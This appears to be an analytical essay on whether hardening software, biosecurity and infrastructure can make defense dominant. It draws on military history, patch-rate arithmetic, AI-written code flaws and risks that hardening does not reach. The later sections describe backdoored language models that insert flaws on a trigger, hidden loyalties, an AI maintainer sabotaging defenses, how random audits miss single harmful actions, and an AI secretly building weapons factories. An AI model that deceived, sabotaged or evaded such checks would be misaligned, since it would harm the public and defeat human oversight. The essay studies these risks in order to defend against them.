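Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began as a war of movement. That September, Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region in about two weeks, because Russia had left few troops there. From then until at least the end of 2025, the front moved slowly. Ukraine's southern offensive of 2023 stalled among minefields and trenches. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Russia captured about 4,200 square kilometers in 2024, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and it suffered very heavy losses in doing so.

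Cheap drones are one reason. They can spot and hit most vehicles within several miles of the front, so neither side can easily gather tanks for an attack. Attackers have responded by sending two or three men at a time, on foot or on motorcycles, to slip between the defenders' positions. When armies learned to jam the drones' radio signals, engineers connected some drones to their operators with long optical fibers, which jamming can't affect.

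Analysts disagree about how much of this is new. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that deep, well-manned defenses have been hard to break for a century, while thin ones still give way. Ukraine's seizure of part of Russia's thinly guarded Kursk region in August 2024 fits his view.

Nobody knows yet whether drones will favor defenders for long. A cheap way to shoot drones down would protect advancing tanks as well as trenches, so it might make offensives practical again. Most hardening doesn't help attackers in this way. When a hospital repairs its software, for example, hackers gain no new way to attack anyone else.

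### What ended the defender's advantage

These cases ended for four main reasons, often in combination, and each reason has some counterpart in software and biology.

| Reason | Military example | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new weapon | Siege guns against castles | A new kind of attack, as Rowhammer was | Something current defenses can't stop, such as mirror bacteria |
| New tactics with existing weapons | Storm troops in 1918, massed tanks in 1940 | Combining several minor flaws | Releasing a known virus in many cities at once |
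| Larger or richer attackers | French mass armies after 1792 | Thousands of AI agents searching at once | More laboratories making more attempts |
| Incomplete coverage | The gap in the French defenses in 1940 | Old machines that nobody patches | Buildings without filters |

An attacker's size should matter less in software and biology than it did on the battlefield. An army with enough men and guns can eventually wear down almost any wall, but more attackers can't break into software with no flaws left or keep an outbreak going once the reproduction number is below 1. This is a good reason to think hardening could last longer than fortresses did.

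New weapons are the harder problem, because being careful with today's defenses can't rule them out. The outcome then depends on whether defenders have time to adapt. Engineers had decades to replace the castle, but France fell in six weeks in 1940. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* contrasts France with the Soviet Union, which suffered about four million casualties in the second half of 1941. The Soviets had so much land between the border and Moscow that they could keep losing ground while they learned to build layered defenses, which stopped the German tanks at Kursk in 1943.

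A software company can often survive a break-in and fix the flaw, much as the Soviet Union survived its early defeats and corrected its mistakes. A sufficiently deadly pandemic would leave everyone with as little chance to recover as France had.

Castles gave defenders the advantage for over three centuries, angled fortresses for more than two, and trenches for less than four years. These few famous cases are weak evidence that faster technology makes defense dominance shorter, and the trenches' advantage might have lasted longer in a less exhausting war. Van Evera finds that conquest in Europe as a whole has become easier and then harder three times since 1789, in phases that lasted roughly 15 to 50 years. He acknowledges that conquest was never easy in an absolute sense.

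The last of his phases began in 1945, and he thinks it gave defenders their greatest advantage yet, because no country can conquer another that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But this advantage comes from deterrence, so it is weak evidence about how long hardening lasts.

### Whether strong defenses bring peace

Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera argue that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Jervis wrote that when offense has the advantage, attacking becomes the best way for a country to protect what it has. Two countries that only want to be safe may then attack each other out of fear.

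Van Evera lists ten ways that easy conquest can lead to war, and one of them concerns surprise attacks. Suppose a country has half as many troops as its rival, but a surprise attack would leave it with twice as many. If an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender to win, the surprise achieves little, because neither country could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, whichever country strikes first can win the war, so each has a reason to strike before the other does.

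He also thinks the balance reinforces itself. States buy whichever weapons work best, so when defense is strong they buy fewer offensive ones, their neighbors feel safer, and everyone can spend less. This is one of the better reasons to hope a defense-dominant world would be stable. But states that feel safe behind their own defenses also do less to help others, so an aggressor can defeat its victims one at a time.

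As evidence, Van Evera compares how easy conquest was in Europe with how easy leaders thought it was, counting alliances as well as weapons.

| Period | Conquest was | Leaders thought it was | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | In between | In between | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Easier | Easier | High |
| 1815–56 | Harder | Harder | Low |
| 1856–71 | Easier | Easier | Medium |
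| 1871–90 | Harder | Harder | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Harder | Easier | High |
| 1919–45 | Easier | Easier | High |
| 1945–1990s | Harder | Harder | Low |

This striking pattern rests on his own estimates, which he made knowing when the wars had happened. Alliances also explain much of it. Between 1856 and 1871, rifles and railroads were already making defense stronger, but Britain had withdrawn from European affairs, so Prussia could fight Denmark, Austria and France without anyone stepping in. Better defensive weapons may therefore not bring peace if potential victims lose their allies.

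The most important row is 1890 to 1918, the only one in which leaders were wrong overall about whether attack or defense had the advantage. Machine guns and railroads had made conquest very hard, yet every major European army planned to attack. General Joseph Joffre wanted a larger standing army because he thought a war would be decided before France's reservists could mobilize, which took three or four weeks. In July 1914, Russia and France rushed to mobilize because they feared being late. The defenses then worked about as well as defenses can, and millions of soldiers died in the fighting.

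Van Evera concludes that beliefs about the balance between offense and defense affect the risk of war even more than the balance itself. His evidence comes heavily from one period, but the mechanism is plausible, since a defense deters only attackers who believe it will work. If hackers wrongly think they can break into a power grid, they will try, though they lose far less by failing than an invading army does.

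Overestimating defense can also be dangerous. In the late 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union thought defense was stronger than it was, so German expansion alarmed them less and they did less to unite against it. This gave Hitler an opportunity that the weapons of the time alone would not have given him.

Some scholars doubt the theory. James Fearon has argued that easy conquest should make leaders more careful, because they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who reasoned this way. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that countries quarrel for political reasons, and that the offense-defense balance doesn't cause wars but affects whether a country thinks fighting is worthwhile. He also doubts that defensive weapons can reassure a rival, because an aggressor can pretend to be peaceful and later use the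 same forces to attack.

If Blagden is right, hardening can make an attack less attractive but doesn't resolve the quarrel. Someone with a reason to attack will keep looking for a new weapon or a gap in the defenses, so defenders can't assume that a long peace means their enemies have lost interest.

### Why the middle may be worst

A shift toward defense may not help at first. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that states do worst when neither offense nor defense has much advantage.

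One reason is that extra weapons matter most in the middle. The model gives the attacker's chance of winning as:

chance of winning = m × attacker's arms ÷ (m × attacker's arms + defender's arms)

Here m measures the advantage of offense over defense, and a value of 1 means that neither has an advantage. Suppose two states have equal arms and the attacker then doubles its own. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent. If m is 10, it rises only from 91 to 95 percent, and if m is one-tenth, from 9 to 17 percent. States therefore have the strongest reason to keep buying weapons when m is close to 1.

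Wars in the middle range also last longer than those in which offense is strong. In the model, a war is a series of campaigns, each of which may end in a stalemate and lead to another. An average war takes about 1.1 campaigns when m is 10 and two when m is 1. It would take 11 when m is one-tenth, but strong defenses usually deter such wars at low cost.

States do better again under strong offense largely because one conquers the other and nobody has to pay for arms anymore. The paper's examples include China. Van Evera counts about 200 Chinese states in the eighth century BCE and seven by the late fifth. As mass infantry and siege engines made conquest easier, the state of Qin took over all the rest in nine years, finishing in 221 BCE. Supporters of hardening want to avoid a decisive actor like Qin, so they have little reason to value this part of the result.

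Bressler, Trager and Dafoe compare fixed balances between offense and defense and don't model a move from one to another. Gradual hardening would pass through the worst stage only if their comparison holds at every step and offense starts with a strong advantage. If the balance starts in the middle of the range, hardening would improve things immediately. Their result also doesn't hold if the losses from war would outweigh the gains from even a certain victory, which they think may already be true for many countries because of nuclear weapons.

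The warning therefore applies mainly to states that might conquer each other. It applies much less to pandemics, because a terrorist who releases a virus doesn't unite the survivors under one government and end the arms race. Partial defenses against disease don't sacrifice that benefit, so they should help from the start.

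## Keeping defenses in place

Neglected software becomes easier to attack every month because people keep discovering flaws in it, whereas a neglected fortress can stand for decades. Blank objected that the work of hardening never ends. How much that matters depends on what the work costs and whether people will keep paying for it once attacks are rare.

### How many flaws are open at once

A simple formula gives the number of flaws open to attack at any time:

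open flaws = new flaws per year × average years until users install a fix

Suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws a year to the software a country relies on. If each flaw stays open for two weeks, about 38 are open at any moment, and if each stays open for six months, about 500 are. The number holds steady only while people fix flaws as fast as programmers add them. If repairs stop, it rises by 1,000 a year, and if people can fix only 900 a year, it keeps rising by 100 a year.

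Repair time here starts when a flaw enters software that people use, which may be long before anyone notices it. Published repair times leave out this early period and are still well above two weeks. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* describes Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organizations, covering the year to October 2025. The median time to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 days to 43. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent.

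They made 63.7 million repairs, about 30 percent more than the year before, according to Security Point Break (2026), a blog summarizing the same study. But the number of flaws to deal with, counting each affected machine separately, rose from 296 million to 527 million. Some of that rise may come from wider monitoring.

### Whether AI adds flaws faster than it removes them

AI speeds up both writing code and fixing it. If it doubles the number of new flaws and halves the time needed to fix each one, the number of open flaws stays the same.

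People are finding more flaws. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* gives 48,448 published flaws for 2025, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a forecast of about 66,000 for 2026. Epoch AI (2026) notes a large jump in reports around the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. But these counts include old flaws that were already open before anyone reported them, so they don't show whether programmers are adding flaws faster.

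Studies of new code are more useful. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 open-source projects for about a year. Programmers later changed AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they changed them to correct mistakes at a 49 percent higher rate. An automated scanner also flagged 1.51 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in the AI's code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 changes made with AI and found that they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

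Scanners flag suspicious patterns, many of which no attacker could use, and the results vary between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords and similar secrets left in 2.2 percent of the code contributions people made, 0.5 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex, and 3.3 percent of those from Claude Code.

If AI doubles the amount of code a team writes, and each line has 1.5 times as many real flaws, the team adds three times as many flaws as before. To keep the number of unfixed flaws from growing, it has to fix each one in a third of the time. Verizon's figures suggest that most organizations were getting slower at fixing flaws, although those figures predate the strongest AI tools.

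Unfixed flaws can also spread to new code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same programming tasks in two versions of real projects, one where the code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was flawed. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the flawed version, because agents used the existing code as a template. In a separate test, agents wrote new web applications alongside unrelated ones, and flaws in those unrelated applications made a much smaller difference.

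Copying changes the formula. Suppose programmers add b flaws a year on their own, agents copy each open flaw k times a year, and a fix takes T years. Then:

open flaws = b × T ÷ (1 − k × T)

If 1,000 original flaws appear each year and each open flaw is copied once a year, a two-week repair time leaves about 40 flaws open, compared with 38 without copying. A six-month repair time leaves 1,000 open instead of 500. If repairs take a year or more, the number grows without limit. The copying rate is invented, but the calculation shows why slow repair could do much more harm as agents write more of the code.

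In the same study, Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, and the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time. If a check before release caught that share of all new flaws, a threefold increase in new flaws would shrink to about nine-tenths of the original number. All the code under review contained a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms on good code. Still, AI could plausibly reduce the number of open flaws if teams use it to check code as well as write it. Many teams don't check at all, and Xia and Miller found that AI-written code needed more upkeep in projects that accepted more changes without review.

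### Equipment that nobody updates

A short typical repair time can hide a small group of machines that never get repaired. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 new flaws each year take two weeks to fix, while the other 50 are in equipment that stays in use for ten years without being patched. About 537 flaws are then open at any time, and 500 of them are in the old equipment. Cutting the two-week repair time to one day would reduce the total by only about 34.

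Hospitals have a lot of such equipment. Claroty's *State of CPS Security Report* (2025) covers more than 2.25 million connected medical devices in 351 healthcare organizations. Of these organizations, 99 percent had devices with flaws that attackers were already using, and 28 percent of imaging devices, such as X-ray machines and scanners, had flaws of this kind. In a 2026 survey reported by 24x7 Magazine, 28 percent of healthcare organizations said they ran equipment that its maker no longer supported, and 44 percent said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws.

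Claroty sells protection for these devices, and another security company, RunSafe, ran the survey. Independent data are scarce. An adviser at the US Food and Drug Administration told RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, that old devices are hard to count because the records are scattered among hospitals, clinics and patients' homes. The danger may also be smaller than the counts suggest. The US Congress's auditor, GAO (2023), reported that, according to the available data, attackers had not commonly broken into hospitals through flaws in medical devices. But attackers may have had easier ways in, such as stolen passwords, and could turn to the devices if hospitals blocked those.

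Replacing a working scanner is expensive, and a new one may not work with the hospital's other systems. A machine can also become outdated when a vendor stops supporting its software. Forescout's *The Riskiest Devices of 2026* (2026) reports that the share of unsupported Windows systems in healthcare rose after Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Better AI can't repair a device whose maker has gone out of business and whose software nobody can legally or safely change. The hospital can put such a device on a separate network that accepts only the connections it needs. This protects it from many flaws at once, but someone has to make sure later changes don't reconnect it to the main network.

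### When success removes the reason to pay

Measles shows how defenses can weaken after they work. Before the vaccine, the disease infected three to four million Americans a year and killed 400 to 500 of them. By 2000 it had stopped spreading continuously in the United States, so most parents today decide whether to vaccinate their children without ever having seen a case.

According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from 95.2 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. Measles dies out only if about 93 percent of people are immune, so a drop of less than three points mattered. In 2025 the country had more than 2,000 confirmed cases, the most in over three decades, and three people died. Some places were far below the national average, including the Texas county at the center of the largest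 outbreak, where coverage was only about 82 percent.

Complacency is only part of the explanation. The pandemic interrupted routine appointments, and campaigners had spent years telling parents that vaccines were dangerous. But parents are easier to persuade of this when the disease is rare.

Pandemic funding faded even faster. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and in 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five. Congress funded neither plan, although Covid had killed about a million Americans by then. In 2025 the government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Officials said they doubted the vaccines worked well enough, so this was partly a dispute about which defenses to buy, but the effect on preparedness may be similar to that of fading support.

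Airlines are the best counterexample. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying fell from about 1 in 350,000 per flight in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Safety work continued for half a century because airlines lose customers and expensive planes in crashes, regulators can ground a plane that misses an inspection, and independent investigators publish the causes of accidents. Confidential reports of near misses also keep the danger visible in years without a crash. NASA has collected them since 1976 from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from punishment in return.

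Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had already come dangerously close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times in about three years.

Aviation safety is also an easier task than security, because attackers adapt to defenses and accidents don't. But security could use aviation's methods. The United States set up a board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks much as it investigates plane crashes. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were looking into Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. Regular test attacks by paid teams could also serve as near misses, giving officials recent failures to cite when they defend a budget.

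### Who pays when nobody is in charge

Without a decisive actor, nobody can order everyone to maintain their defenses. Much of this work is a public good, which means people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose repairing a free program would cost $1 million and save each of 1,000 companies $10,000. The repair is worth $10 million in total, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $990,000, so each waits for the others.

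Other defenses have a weakest-link problem, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated with an island surrounded by dikes. If nineteen families build walls three meters high and the twentieth builds one only a meter high, the sea comes in over the lowest wall, and raising the others doesn't help. A shared fund can solve the public-good problem, but here the money has to reach the family with the low wall. Rich countries faced a similar problem with smallpox, which ended only after vaccination teams reached the poorest places where it survived.

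**Liability.** Buterin wants the law to hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm and can afford to pay for it. He likes making an AI's users liable because they decide what it does, but some users are poor or anonymous. So he suggests also holding liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centers a reason to secure their machines without a central authority telling them how.

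The liability proposal suits ordinary damage better than catastrophe. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI will use its machines to cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $5,000 a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. After a worse disaster, there might be no courts left to make it pay. Owners also can't always repair their equipment, such as a hospital scanner that its maker no longer supports, so makers should probably be liable too. Buterin accepts that liability won't restrain armed forces.

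**Insurance.** Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between $5,000 and $10 million, because insurers can charge careless owners more. Owners of American nuclear plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant, so each owner has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But insurers avoid covering losses that could hit all their customers at once. Since 2023, the Lloyd's market in London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

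**Standards.** Minimum standards suit weakest-link problems because they strengthen the weakest defenses. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan how they will fix security flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, will generally require sellers of other connected products to provide security updates for at least five years. Neither rule does much for equipment already in use, and a new machine that runs for 15 years may still go without updates for the last ten. Poor clinics may also need money to meet minimum standards.

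**Public funding.** Governments can pay directly for security work that many people rely on. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid people to maintain widely used open-source programs, including curl. But public services can also fall behind. Many companies decide what to patch first using free severity ratings from NIST, an American standards agency, and Tenable warns that most new flaws won't come with a rating. Funders also have to pay for fixing flaws, because the capacity to do so is scarce. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes how easily produced AI-written reports overwhelmed programs that reward people for finding flaws, while the capacity to fix them barely grew.

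The most promising approach seems to be a combination of standards for new products, compulsory insurance for owners who could cause great harm, and public money for old equipment and volunteer projects. Many governments could adopt these measures separately, so none would need power over the others. The weakest-link problem would remain in countries that refused.

### Leaving the upkeep to AI

AI could make maintenance so cheap that who pays for it matters much less. It could keep up the work in quiet years, when people get bored, and look after programs whose developers have moved on. If it cut the average time to fix a flaw from six months to one day, the 500 open flaws in the first example would fall to about three.

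But everyone might then depend on whoever runs the AI. Its owner could go bankrupt or raise the price tenfold after the engineers who once did the work have found other jobs. Flaws would then accumulate at about 83 a month, so the country would be back at 500 in six months, and the number would keep rising. A maintainer can also cause harm by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

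Attackers may try to become maintainers themselves. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program included in many Linux systems. It was planted by someone using a false name, who had spent more than two years helping the program's overworked volunteer maintainer and had gained the power to release new versions. An AI that repaired much of the world's software would have this power over far more programs, and if it were hostile, it could sabotage the defenses it maintained. The owner of such an AI could start to resemble a decisive actor, even if nobody had intended to create one.

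Defenders can reduce this dependence by using several unrelated suppliers, installing updates on a few machines first, and keeping staff who can undo them. For small, critical programs, they can also require a machine-checked proof with each update. These precautions look wasteful in a year when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut. A hospital or power company could test them by suspending its main AI maintainer for a week each year and checking whether repairs continue.

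## Dangers that hardening does not reach

An AI that maintains the world's software could do great harm without breaking in anywhere, because people would already have given it access. Other dangers would remain even if hardening worked so well that nobody could find a usable flaw in important software, every outbreak died out, and no forged video fooled a bank or a ministry. People could still lose power gradually without any attack, or lose it to their own leaders, an AI they trusted or a much stronger army. Even if they were safe from each other, they could still compete in ways that harm them all.

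### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that societies serve people largely because they need them. Voting and shopping give people some control, but the need for human work may matter more. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to educate people and avoid angering them. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

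Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, a company that insists on human workers and human approval loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want. The government collects most of its taxes from AI companies and uses AI in place of officials and police, so it loses little by ignoring citizens. AI also produces most of what people read and watch. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AIs can keep spreading one even if its followers do badly.

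Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. If people without wages live on government payments, the government gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If they ask for protection from manipulative AI content, the government gains control over what they hear about the government itself. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

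The drift could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with colleagues who use AI. If those colleagues get more done while letting the AI's judgment replace their own, a growing share of important work will stop reflecting human values.

People might stay comfortable while they lose influence, which makes it hard to say when the loss has become a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

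The closest existing examples are countries that live on oil money rather than taxes. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. In fact, most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live fairly well but can't vote out their rulers, so these two countries are better examples of comfort without influence. Norway shows that oil money doesn't have to weaken a democracy, though it was already a stable one when it found its oil. That timing fits the proposal's main point, that governments should pass taxes on AI use while they still need their citizens.

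Tom Davidson makes the main criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but by default humans would still own the companies. Their AIs could invest for them, and governments could tax AI earnings. He therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power. The leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies could have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that if AIs reliably do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

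One reply is that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on shares and loses them has nothing to fall back on. Owners can also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal power can also become ceremonial. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. The comparison with the King is weak, though, because English kings lost much of their power through rebellion, not through slow, unnoticed change.

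It is also unclear whether AI advisers would help leaders cooperate. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's coauthors imagines neighboring communities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The coauthor isn't certain whether the diplomats would end the race or invent cleverer threats that make a settlement harder. Davidson argues fairly persuasively that some people would keep their power, but billions of others would still lose theirs.

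Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe how each change makes the next one worse, but not how an angry public might resist and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. Nobody knows whether public resistance or corporate influence would be stronger. Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives, so resistance might replace a slow decline with a violent struggle.

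Hardening does almost nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, because there is no attack to stop. It could even do harm if a government used the same defenses to make itself immune to protest. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make. They also suggest requiring human approval for critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that adopts them gives up growth. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

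### Leaders who no longer need followers

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to do it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this obstacle. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only him. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, so that military robots pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

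Hidden loyalties are possible in principle. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. Anthropic researchers later found that simple measurements inside such models could reveal when they were about to misbehave, but these may not detect a loyalty that someone has hidden more carefully.

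Ordinary hardening helps somewhat before a coup, because good security at an AI company makes it harder for one employee or a foreign spy to plant a loyalty in a model during training. But security does little against the person in charge. A verified system that follows authorized orders will follow one to arrest the opposition, unless its specification forbids this and the leader can't change the specification.

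After a coup, strong defenses may protect the new regime. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in less than four years, and their rule ended in 1979 only because Vietnam invaded. Vietnam invaded for its own reasons, but the invasion stopped the mass killing. In a world where attacks reliably fail, no foreign army could remove such a regime, and rebels would face AI police that never change sides.

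Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to check their systems for hidden loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share the most capable ones with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier and require it to obey the law rather than a particular official. Such rules are probably easiest to pass while leaders still depend on the people who would insist on them.

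A plotter who relies on AI also takes a large risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup could hand power to the AI.

### A trusted AI on the inside

The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with breaks, from 1979 to 2001. At one point the bureau had him help search for a Russian spy in its ranks. Better locks would not have stopped him, because his job required him to have access.

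Hardening also doesn't stop a trusted AI from doing harm, because the AI can use the permissions it already has instead of a zero-day. An AI that repairs a hospital's computers must be able to change them, and one that runs a power grid must be able to switch parts of it off.

In the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, people lose because the leading company wrongly thinks it has aligned its AI. Kokotajlo used this ending to answer Buterin's proposal that everyone should have a personal AI that is loyal to them. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people have no trustworthy adviser. Eli Lifland, who also worked on the scenario, replied that it may matter more whether people can tell if an AI is aligned. If they can, they may still have time to take away its access.

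Several measures help even when people can't tell. People can give each AI only the access its task needs, so that an AI that schedules surgery can't change drug doses. They can divide authority, so that no single AI can both propose and approve a dangerous action. As with the officials who shared one adviser, this helps little if both AIs are copies of the same model, because the copies may cooperate. They can also check the AI's work. Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) had a weaker but trusted model examine code from a stronger, untrusted one, and people reviewed a limited share of the most suspicious code.

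Checking works much better against harm that takes many actions than against harm that takes one. Suppose people review one in every 100 of an AI's actions at random and always recognize sabotage. If the AI needs 300 harmful actions to steal a company's designs, the reviewers have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If it needs one action to shut down a power grid, the chance is 1 percent, and they may review that action only after the grid is down. Any action that could cause a disaster by itself therefore needs approval in advance.

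Hardening partly helps here, but it has to isolate the parts of a system from each other as well as protect the whole system from outside. A verified kernel can enforce limits on an AI, but it can't prevent the AI from misusing the permissions it has, and competition will push companies to grant it more.

### Overwhelming force

Nine countries together have about 12,000 nuclear warheads. None of the defenses against hackers or viruses would stop a missile. Suppose a country fires 1,500 warheads at its rival, and a shield far better than any that exists stops 95 percent of them. The other 75 could still destroy the rival's largest cities.

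Hardening would partly help after such a war. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to do this, but food stocks and crops that can grow in the cold would save lives either way. Hardening also makes it more difficult for a hacker to fake a warning of attack, but it doesn't prevent accidental errors. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning a false alarm.

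A missile shield could also be harmful, because a rival might fear that its own missiles would no longer deter an attack. People who work on nuclear risk therefore tend to recommend smaller arsenals, more time for leaders to decide, and human control over any launch.

A state or AI could also win by outgrowing everyone else. Suppose two countries start with equal industries, and AI lets one double its output every year while the other takes two years. After ten years, the first produces 32 times as much as the second. If defense has a 10-to-1 cost advantage and both countries spend the same share of their output on arms, the first country's faster growth cancels that advantage in less than seven years. Kokotajlo's France could lose to an army of robots this way, even with a secure power grid.

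Seth Herd, who called hardening a stopgap, describes a hidden version of this in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Someone orders an AI to hide, build factories that make more factories, and use them to improve itself and design weapons until it has one that is sure to work. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. Network security wouldn't prevent this, because the AI doesn't have to break into anything while it prepares. Herd thinks that if many people control such AIs, whoever attacks first will probably win.

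A commenter objected that if striking first works so well, a responsible group could use that advantage to prevent all later attacks. Herd replied that the worst people will risk mass destruction while responsible people hesitate. He acknowledges that the nuclear standoff has held so far, though among only nine countries. He thinks a few governments with such AIs might coexist for a time, but not indefinitely.

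Herd's scenario depends on factories that nobody has built and on keeping them secret. Large factories use a lot of energy and give off heat, so other countries might find them if they were looking. Looking requires inspectors and satellites, which hardening doesn't provide. Herd's remedy relies on a decisive actor, because he hopes that the first people to control such an AI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, enforce it with as little violence as possible, and share the benefits widely.

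### Secure rivals that keep competing

Even countries that can't conquer each other may compete in ways that hurt their own people. Suppose one requires human approval for important decisions and its economy grows 3 percent a year, while another lets AI decide everything and grows 6 percent. After 25 years, the second economy is more than twice the size of the first. The careful country may abandon its rules to catch up, even if both would be better off with such rules.

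In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values are at a built-in disadvantage once AI can do everything people do. A society that spends part of its wealth on care for the old has less to invest than one that doesn't. Over a long enough time, the societies that care least about anything but growth could end up with most of the world's resources.

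In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge calls futures with one dominant AI "monotheism" and those with many rivals "polytheism," and asks how human values might survive among the rivals. A defense-dominant world without a decisive actor is polytheist. It avoids rule by a single power, but nobody can order everyone to stop competing.

Hardening does help in one important way, by letting a country grow more slowly than its rivals and still survive. If armed rivals could seize the country, it would have to match their growth. Strong defenses remove that threat, so falling behind only leaves the country poorer than its rivals, which its people can choose to accept.

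Hardening protects only what people already hold. It doesn't decide who gets unclaimed resources, such as those in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense has the advantage there at perhaps 80 percent. On that view, leaving reckless expansion unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's expected value. The number is a guess, but even someone fairly confident in defense can see a large remaining danger.

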